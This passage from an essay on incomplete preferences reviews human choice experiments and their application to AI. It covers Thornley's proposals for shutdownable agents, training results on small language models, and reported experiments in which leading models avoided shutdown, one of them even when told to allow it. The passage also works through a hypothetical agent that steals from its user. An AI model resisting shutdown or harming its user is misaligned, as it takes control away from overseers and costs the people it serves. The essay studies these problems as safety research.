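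The table shows how this can reveal a gap. One subject is sure that Urn B gives her a 50% chance of winning, while another can say only that the chance is between 42% and 58%.

| Winning balls in Urn A | Sure of 50% | Between 42% and 58% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | prefers B | prefers B |
| 45 | prefers B | gap |
| 50 | indifferent | gap |
| 55 | prefers A | gap |
| 60 | prefers A | prefers A |

Anyone who is sure of the odds should use the random device at most once, but about half of the subjects used it several times. In a control experiment, Cettolin and Riedl replaced Urn B with a safe payment, and hardly anyone used the device more than once. So the subjects were probably not careless or ignoring differences of five balls. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), concludes that about half of the subjects behaved consistently with a variant of Bewley's model,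 in which gaps in preferences come from imprecise beliefs.

Some subjects may instead have strictly preferred the random device. A person who dislikes unknown odds can hedge by mixing Urn B with Urn A, and on some theories she may strictly prefer the mixture even though her preferences are complete. Halevy and colleagues explain that Cettolin and Riedl therefore also measured how much subjects would pay to mix. Someone who strictly prefers mixing should be willing to pay something for it, so people who mix repeatedly but won't pay are more likely to have incomplete preferences. Nielsen and Rigotti take the results to show that both kinds of people exist.

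The control experiment is hard to reconcile with Nielsen and Rigotti's finding that gaps are about as common when people know the odds. Different counting methods may explain part of the conflict. Nielsen and Rigotti counted anyone who answered "I don't know" at least once in 50 comparisons, whereas Cettolin and Riedl looked for repeated use of the device in a single list. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva also used known odds, and 50 to 75% of their subjects randomised in a way that suggests a range of imprecise preferences. They accept that a taste for randomising could also explain this.

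Halevy and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish gaps in preferences from hedging. In each of 12 rounds, 218 students at the University of Toronto looked at two shapes and considered bets on which was larger, with a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. For each bet, a student said what chance of winning would make a lottery for the same prize as good as the bet. She could give a range instead of a single number. The experimenters then drew a lottery at random, and if its chance of winning fell within her range, she received either the bet or the lottery with equal probability.

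Suppose a student gives a range of 45% to 55% for the left shape and the same range for the right.

1. When the lottery offers a 55% chance, she accepts an even mixture of the lottery and the bet on the left shape. If her preferences are complete, she must consider this mixture at least as good as the lottery.
2. The same is true of an even mixture of the lottery and the bet on the right shape.
3. If she likes hedging, or at least doesn't mind it, she must also consider an even mixture of those two mixtures at least as good as the lottery.
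4. Exactly one of the two bets wins, so this last mixture gives her a chance of ½ × 55% + ½ × 50% = 52.5%.
5. She must therefore consider a 52.5% chance of the prize at least as good as a 55% chance, which is absurd.

This conclusion does not follow for a student with a gap in her preferences. Step 1 fails for her because she can accept a mixture without judging it at least as good as the lottery.

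Students gave at least one range in 41% of rounds. In 43% of those, or about one round in six overall, their answers were inconsistent with every complete preference that favours hedging or is neutral about it, given some weak further assumptions. In 53% of all rounds, their answers fitted ordinary expected utility with a single probability. Halevy and colleagues assume that students treated each question separately, but the violations were often large, and students spent longer on rounds with a range. This is probably the strongest evidence that some gaps are neither errors nor hedges, but it concerns only imprecise beliefs, because every student wanted the same prize.

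### Gaps and arbitrary anchors

Many psychologists think people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever the question brings to mind, instead of reporting one they already had. The polluted-beach experiment, in which the format of the question changed the answers, supports this view. Cailloux and Destercke interpret framing effects, in which people's preferences change predictably with the description of the options, as a sign that people lack a clear intuitive preference between some pairs of options.

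In an experiment published in 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had business students write down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price, say whether they would pay that price for various goods, and then state the most they would pay for each. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness".

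A preferential gap could explain both findings. Suppose a student prefers the keyboard to $15 and prefers $60 to the keyboard, but has no preference between the keyboard and any sum in between. She still has to name a price, and an irrelevant number may determine which one she picks. She can then keep her other prices consistent with it. On this account, she has some stable preferences, and the anchor affects her answers only where she has no preference.

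*Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) presents a general theory of this kind. It divides rational choice into evaluation, in which a person forms preferences that may be incomplete, and implementation, in which she adopts a policy for acting on them. She may be conservative, as under Mandler's rule of keeping what one has, or she may pick arbitrarily and then stay consistent with her pick. The theory treats the endowment effect, attachment to the status quo, the influence of sunk costs and coherent arbitrariness as potentially rational results of such policies. For example, someone who follows Thornley's policy may seem to be honouring a sunk cost.

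Psychologists usually attribute the endowment effect to loss aversion, meaning that people mind losing a thing more than they would enjoy gaining it. *Choices without preferences* argues that the new theory explains the effect better, through conservatism. An older experiment makes this doubtful for at least one kind of good. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler reported in 1990 that people who owned a mug asked about $7 for it, while buyers offered about $3. A third group owned no mug and chose between receiving one and receiving cash, so they had nothing to be conservative about. Their typical value was also close to $3, as loss aversion predicts. If people simply had no preference between a mug and any sum from $3 to $7, we might expect this group's values to be spread across that range.

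The theory also needs independent evidence of where each person's gaps are. Otherwise, its supporters could explain any odd choice by assuming a gap wherever they need one. One test would be to ask the student beforehand which prices she would definitely refuse to pay for the keyboard. If an anchor later led her to offer one of those prices, a gap in her preferences would not explain it.

### Decisions about a whole life

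In *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, Burone and Decancq (2026) studied a question closer to the graduate's choice of career than choices involving small gambles, headsets or gift cards. They asked 2,050 Dutch adults to compare their own lives with imaginary ones that had perfect health and social relations but less income. Someone with €1,800 a month would first consider such a life on €900. If she preferred it, the next offer was €450, and if she preferred her own life, it was €1,350. The questions kept narrowing the range for up to ten rounds, or until she answered "Don't know".

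Twenty-six percent of respondents gave that answer. They tended to take longer over it than over other answers, which suggests that they weren't just trying to finish quickly. It was more common among people in worse health, whose own lives differed more from a life in perfect health. But it was also more common among people who found the questions unclear, so some who gave it may have been confused.

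The remaining 74% gave definite answers, and ten rounds narrowed the range to less than €2 a month for someone with an income of €1,800. It is hard to believe that so many people know so precisely what perfect health is worth to them. Many probably reached a gap in their preferences and answered anyway, so 26% may be an underestimate. Burone and Decancq also warn that the first offer, half of a person's income, may have acted as an anchor.

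The gaps greatly affected who seemed worst off. Burone and Decancq measured each person's well-being by the income that, with perfect health and social relations, would be as good as her present life. For someone with a gap, this measure is a range of incomes. When they ranked people first by the bottom of the range and then by the top, fewer than half of those in the lowest tenth on the first ranking were also in the lowest tenth on the second.

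Higher stakes could make gaps in people's preferences rarer or more common. People usually think harder about a career than about a headset, and the St Andrews experiments suggest that thinking can close some gaps. But careers differ in more respects than gambles do, and Nielsen and Rigotti's participants had more trouble with dissimilar or complicated gambles. So although the experiments give good evidence that some people have incomplete preferences, we can't use Nielsen and Rigotti's 39% to estimate how many graduates can't rank law against music.

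The economist Steven Levitt studied real decisions of this size in *Heads or Tails* (2021). He invited people struggling with decisions such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship to toss a coin on a website to help them decide. People whose toss favored making a change were much more likely to make it than those whose toss went the other way. For important decisions, the people whose toss favored change were also happier six months later.

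People who let a coin influence such a decision probably have no firm preference. But they might be indifferent, or they might believe that one option is better without knowing which. Changing made them happier on average, which suggests that many of them didn't know which option was better or were too cautious. This result is also a practical objection to Mandler's rule. However, people care about more than happiness, and changing jobs or partners may also change the standards by which they judge their lives.

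Levitt's volunteers took part because they were already stuck, so his study can't show how common such indecision is. It also lacked a test like Savage's. To find out whether a volunteer torn about leaving her job had a gap in her preferences, Levitt would have had to ask whether another $500 a year would make her stay.

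## What follows for artificial agents?

Unlike psychologists, who have to find out what preferences people have, engineers can partly choose the preferences of the artificial agents they build, so we can ask both whether those preferences will be complete and whether they should be. A separate question is whether a complete utility function can represent the values of the people the agent works for. For example, an assistant that ranks every option might work for the graduate who can't rank law against music, and a person with complete preferences might want an assistant whose preferences are incomplete.

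### Agents with no preference about when they stop

The most developed argument for giving an agent gaps in its preferences comes from the problem of shutting it down. An agent with almost any goal can achieve more by continuing to run, so a capable one might manipulate its users or copy itself elsewhere to prevent a shutdown. Theorems by Nate Soares and colleagues and by Elliott Thornley show that, under conditions that look mild, including completeness, an agent will usually have a preference about when it shuts down. If the agent is indifferent between a short life and a long one, any small improvement to the long one gives it a reason to resist shutdown, and any to the short one a reason to seek it.

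Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes giving up completeness. He would train agents to have preferences between many pairs of trajectories (possible lives of the agent) of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. For example, an agent built to make paperclips would prefer a two-step life with five paperclips to a two-step life with four, but would have no preference between either of these and a three-step life with a hundred. Unlike the graduate, who would choose law at ten times the salary, Thornley's agent would not gain a preference between lives of different lengths however much one of them improved.

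Thornley uses "preference" to mean a pattern of behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. One might worry that an agent that chooses at random between some options would also decide at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley answers that, outside training, a competent agent never chooses between definite lengths of time before shutdown. Whatever it does, it should give every possible length some probability, because no evidence could change its mind about a length it gave zero probability. It therefore always chooses between lotteries over the same set of lengths, and it can have preferences between those lotteries.

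To work out these preferences, Thornley assumes that a competent agent won't give up resources to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. For example, if you have no preference among the flavours on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel, you won't bribe the seller to bias the spin. This assumption implies that the agent never gives up resources to shift probability between lengths, a condition he calls Neutrality. An agent that satisfies Neutrality would therefore allow shutdown rather than use up one paperclip's worth of resources resisting it.

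| Choice | If it stops after one step | If it stops after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) |

Resisting shutdown produces 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 paperclips on average, and allowing it produces 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. But at each length, allowing it produces one more paperclip than resisting, so a neutral agent allows the shutdown. Thornley thinks neutral agents will nearly always do this, because resisting nearly always uses some resources. He discusses exceptions, such as an agent that happens to build its factory on top of the off switch, or one that takes surviving a shutdown attempt as evidence of its own power and so expects to make more paperclips if it resists and survives.

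Neutrality doesn't settle a choice when one option is better for lives of one length and worse for lives of another. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, by adding transitivity, a weak form of independence, and the assumption that the agent satisfies the expected-utility axioms when choosing among lives of the same length. Under Neutrality+, the agent adds up an option's expected utilities given each length, ignoring how likely each length is, and chooses the option with the highest total.

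Suppose an agent that works to increase its user's bank balance can either earn $1 now or invest and earn $3 at the next step if it is still running. Earning now is worth 1 whether or not the agent stops early, for a total of 2 across the two cases. Investing is worth 0 if the agent stops early and 3 if it doesn't, for a total of 3, so it invests. Thornley thinks such agents can be useful because they plan ahead much as a person would if she were certain that nothing she did could affect when she died.

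Neutrality+ ranks all the lotteries that the agent will face in use, and Thornley accepts that the agent's preferences over them will be complete. The gaps in its preferences are between options it meets only in training. The agent still doesn't maximise expected utility in the usual sense, because its preferences violate independence.

| Lottery | If it stops after one step | If it stops after two steps |
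|---|---|---|
| X | 1 (80% likely) | 6 (20% likely) |
| Y | 1 (20% likely) | 5 (80% likely) |
| Z | cannot happen | 1 (certain) |

The agent prefers X to Y because the two are equally good at one length and X is better at the other. Now suppose a fair coin flip determines whether the agent gets Z or the lottery it chose. If it lives for two steps, choosing X gives it (0.1 × 6 + 0.5 × 1)/0.6, or about 1.8 paperclips on average, while choosing Y gives it (0.4 × 5 + 0.5 × 1)/0.9, or about 2.8. So it now prefers Y. Such an agent may arrange in advance to do something it would later reject, such as building a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if it receives good news. Thornley expects such arrangements to take a lot of resources and therefore to be rare.

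### Training for gaps

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) trained simple agents to have these preferences in gridworlds, small grids where an agent moves from cell to cell. *Towards shutdownable agents: Generalizing stochastic choice in RL agents and LLMs* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The agent faces the same situation 32 times, and its reward shrinks whenever it repeats a length. It can't tell which lengths it chose before, so it does best by choosing one at random and then performing as well as it can at that length.

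The language models trained on 2,048 prompts, each offering two short options and two long ones, with one option better than the other at each length. Cullen and colleagues then tested them on 500 new prompts of the same kind and 500 of a different kind, in which a model could make a later shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score at each length. Doing so always raised its expected score.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
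|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of a long option | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying is the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

After training, both models still preferred the better option within each length and almost never chose the worse one. The fall in the last two rows supports Thornley's argument, because the training never involved giving up score to delay shutdown. But Neutrality requires an agent never to do this, and a model choosing with these probabilities would still do it in at least about a quarter of cases. Llama also learned something cruder than Neutrality, since it became reluctant to delay shutdown even when delaying improved its score at every length.

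Cullen and colleagues define an agent's usefulness in the gridworlds as the share of available coins it collects, given the length it chose. On unfamiliar grids, the new agents scored 11% or 18% higher on this measure than conventionally trained ones, depending on the training algorithm. The researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the new agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

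### A tax on performance

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this definition leaves out a loss. Suppose an agent can press a button to run for three more steps and collect more coins. A conventional agent learns to press it. A neutral agent presses it half the time, even if the later coins are worth a thousand times as much, yet it still counts as maximally useful. Thorstad calls the loss a "safety tax". He compares the agent to a man who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely.

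Thornley replies to a similar comparison that this kind of reasoning goes wrong only for someone who prefers one of the situations to the other. The man would rather pay and stay free than keep his money in jail, but the neutral agent has no preference between a short life and a long one. This shows that the agent makes no mistake by its own standards. Its user may have different standards, however, as another of Thornley's examples makes clear. An agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn a further $100 if it is still running at the next step. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works and a 1% chance if it steals. Stealing is better by $1 at either length, so a neutral agent steals. On average, the user receives

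0.01 × $1 + 0.99 × $101 = $100

from honest work and

0.99 × $2 + 0.01 × $102 = $3

from theft. Thornley answers that the agent will at least let people shut it down and retrain it until it gives enough weight to not stealing. That is a good answer when people notice the harm in time and can repair it.

Thorstad also doubts that the tax is necessary. Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent with complete preferences might take a request to shut down as evidence that continuing would do harm, or care about respecting the request. If so, designers don't need gaps to make it safe. Thornley intends his proposal as a fallback in case designers fail to make agents care about avoiding harm or respecting such requests, so the dispute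 is partly about how likely that failure is.

The experiments that Thorstad reviews don't settle this. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models avoided the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When instructed to allow it, two of them avoided it at most 2% of the time, but the third, Grok 4, still did so 72% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

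### Putting shutdown above everything else

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give up continuity to solve the shutdown problem. They first show that an agent can't be both useful and reliable about shutting down if its utility is the sum of one part for its task and another for shutdown. They then let the value of shutting down depend on whether the user has asked for it, and give her instruction absolute priority over the task, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for evading an order to shut down. They suggest that developers' instructions could take priority over users' requests in the same way.

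Like the official who would give up any sum of money to save a little more forest, this agent has difficulty with risk. Almost everything it does might slightly affect the chance that it will obey a later order. If it gives obedience absolute priority, however small the difference in probability, these differences will decide its choices and its task will hardly ever affect them. A designer could have it ignore differences below some threshold, but would then have to decide how much risk of disobedience to accept in exchange for a useful agent.

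### Do language models have a complete ranking?

Training may already have given language models preferences of their own. *Utility Engineering* (2025) looks for them by collecting a model's choices across many scenarios and checking how well a single utility function fits them all. It reports a better fit for more capable models, and concludes that these models are forming value systems that their developers did not explicitly program.

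In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) makes two objections to this general approach. The first is that a language model asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona isn't going to either city and doesn't want good weather or cheap seafood. Wang argues that it is playing the part of someone who does, by predicting what text comes next. This is a reason for caution about what the answers mean, but it has less force when a model acts through tools and its outputs have consequences. The second objection is that studies of models' economic rationality assume that a model either prefers one option or is indifferent. In Gerasimou's experiment, complete preferences seemed much more common when people had to choose than when they could defer. So if a utility function fits a model's forced choices well, that is only weak evidence that the model's preferences have no gaps.

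Wang goes further and claims that choices alone can't clearly distinguish gaps from ties or uncertainty. This seems too pessimistic about ties, since researchers could use Savage's small-bonus test to tell them from gaps.

The prompts in *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) could be adapted to do this. A model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, but picking 3 also brings a period of human oversight, or of shutdown, rated from 0 to 10. If a model switches from 3 to 2 once the rating reaches 6, we learn roughly how much shutdown one point is worth to it. If it picks at random between 2 and 3 over a range of ratings, we could raise the reward for 3 to four points and see whether it still picks at random. But the prompts also state that the goal is to maximise points, so a model that always picks 3 may be following instructions, in which case its answers reveal little about its attitude to shutdown.

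Measurements by Cullen and colleagues suggest that completeness depends heavily on training. Qwen almost always chose the longer option at first, but split its choices evenly after a single pass through the training prompts. Maximising expected score would have meant paying to delay shutdown every time. Before this training, the two models did so with average probabilities of 0.62 and 0.42, so neither consistently maximised its expected score. Both models are small by current standards, so these figures don't refute the claim that more capable models are more coherent.

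### Preferences as a stand-in for values

An agent could have perfectly coherent preferences and still misrepresent the people it serves. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 widely cited papers on aligning AI with human values. Most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. Smart and colleagues draw on a 2024 critique by the AI researcher Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors, who call this approach "preferentist". The approach assumes that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means satisfying preferences as far as possible, and that matching an AI system to preference data will make it safe.

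Zhi-Xuan and co-authors reject all three assumptions. They make the familiar argument that people can't always trade their values off against each other, as a utility function assumes. But they would object even to a complete ranking, because it leaves out people's reasons for their preferences. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) develops this point. When someone puts her career before her relationships, a list of her choices doesn't show whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Judging by choices alone, someone who scrolls compulsively through social media seems to want more of it. Economists have tried to exclude choices that result from addiction or poor information, but Edelman and colleagues reply that deciding which choices to exclude requires some view of what is good for people.

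Edelman and colleagues recommend "thick models of value", which include the reasons behind a preference. One method asks people what they would pay attention to in a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A survey of preferences would divide people into two camps, but this method might find that many of them want a compassionate answer. That helps, but two compassionate answers might still differ in ways nobody can rank. Edelman and colleagues say their approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors suggest aligning a system with norms suited to its role, but Wang objects that such norms can conflict and produce the same hard choices.

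### When people have to pick

Developers commonly train language models by showing people pairs of answers and asking which is better. They fit a reward model, a kind of utility function, to these judgments and use it to adjust the language model. Benavoli and colleagues point out that the people judging usually can't say that two answers are incomparable, and prove that a person who has to choose anyway will appear irrational in the data the system learns from, since she may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow.

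Suppose the graduate picks law (A) over music (B) half the time and better-paid law (A+) over music half the time, but always picks A+ over A. A typical reward model assumes that people choose each of two options equally often only when both have the same utility. Her first two patterns then imply that A, B and A+ have equal utility, while the third implies that A+ has higher utility than A. No utility function fits all three patterns, so the system attributes some of her answers to error, although she made no mistake.

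This can affect whether a system defers to its user. Suppose an assistant is considering an action that it thinks equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to her. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 on average. If it asks first and she always judges correctly, she will allow only the good action, so asking is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. If it believes that she judges wrongly one time in five, asking is worth

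0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 6 = 3.4,

which is still better than acting. But if it also becomes 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.2 and asking only about 7.5, so it stops asking. A system that mistakes gaps for errors will think its user less reliable than she is. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that it should allow for incomplete preferences, and that it should also keep track of its own uncertainty about what she wants.

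A simple remedy would be to let people answer "incomparable". Wang doubts this would work on a large scale, because ordinary people would need to distinguish incomparability from a tie and from not knowing. Nielsen and Rigotti's results are more encouraging, since their participants seem to have distinguished gaps in their preferences from ties.

### Handing hard choices to people

In a discussion of Chang's essay *Human in the Loop!* (2024), Wang quotes her as arguing that "current technological design makes no room for hard choices". Chang wants AI systems to recognise such choices and leave them to people. She thinks designers who allow only for uncertainty or missing comparisons will overlook choices between options on a par, which a person can settle by committing to one of them.

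Wang describes a study of liver transplants by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues that comes close to this division of labour. A computer simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers, such as ranking patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance from the donor. It discarded any policy that did worse than another on some measure and no better on the rest. The remaining policies balanced total deaths against regional fairness in different ways, and the researchers left the choice among them to policymakers.

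The computer didn't identify which of those choices were hard. As Wang explains, two policies can both survive this filter even though everyone would prefer one of them or be indifferent between them. Adding up the goals with fixed weights can't identify hard choices either, since it always produces a winner or a tie. Wang suggests giving an AI system several reward models with slightly different weights and having it treat a choice as hard when the models disagree. This is a multi-utility representation. With the graduate's two utility functions, the system would treat law against music as a hard choice, but not A+ against A. Designers would still have to decide which weights to include, and with too wide a range the system would treat almost every choice as hard.

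Wang also asks whether an AI system that has found a hard choice could resolve it by coming to prefer one option through deliberation, as a person may do by reconsidering her aims. Tossing a coin or applying fixed weights would select an option without producing a preference. Wang argues that current systems can't resolve hard choices this way because they revise their objectives only within frameworks that people have designed. Wang wants them to be able to mainly because some choices leave no time to consult anyone and seem too serious to settle at random. But a system that could change its objectives might also drift away from what people want and become harder to understand, so Wang doesn't recommend building one yet. The inability seems harmless for choices like the graduate's. She may want an assistant to help her compare careers, but she probably doesn't want it to change its own values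 and choose for her.

### Acting without an answer

Some systems can't wait for a person to decide. The software that steers a self-driving car has to pick a path at every moment, and Wang accepts that handing every hard choice to the driver would defeat the software's purpose and create serious dangers. Engineers instead combine safety, comfort, progress and energy use into a single score, with weights they adjust in test scenarios. Wang observes that nobody claims these weights represent a defensible ethical judgment.

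So a system that acts must settle its trade-offs, but that doesn't mean the people it serves have a complete ranking for it to discover. The engineers could choose any weights within an acceptable range, much as the graduate could pick either career. They shouldn't treat the chosen weights as evidence of what passengers value, because another system might then infer from the car's behaviour that passengers would accept a precise amount of extra risk to avoid a minute's delay.

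Another reply is that designers don't need incomplete preferences, because an assistant can be uncertain about its user's utility function instead. For a single decision, this often works just as well. Suppose an assistant puts the graduate's two functions on a common scale and thinks each is equally likely to be the true one. It will then value law at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, and music at the same. If it can ask her, it will, because her answer could lead to a much better choice. If it can't, it will choose A+ over music, which she doesn't consider a mistake.

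The difference appears after she answers. Suppose she says "law", and the assistant assumes that she would say this 90% of the time if the first function were correct and 10% of the time if the second were. It now gives the first function a probability of 90%, values law at 9.5 and music at 5.5, and has much less reason to ask again. If she has a gap in her preferences and picked law arbitrarily, the assistant has learned something false about her. A designer could avoid this by having the assistant also consider that she may have no single utility function. It could then test that possibility by asking whether slightly better pay for a musician would change her answer.
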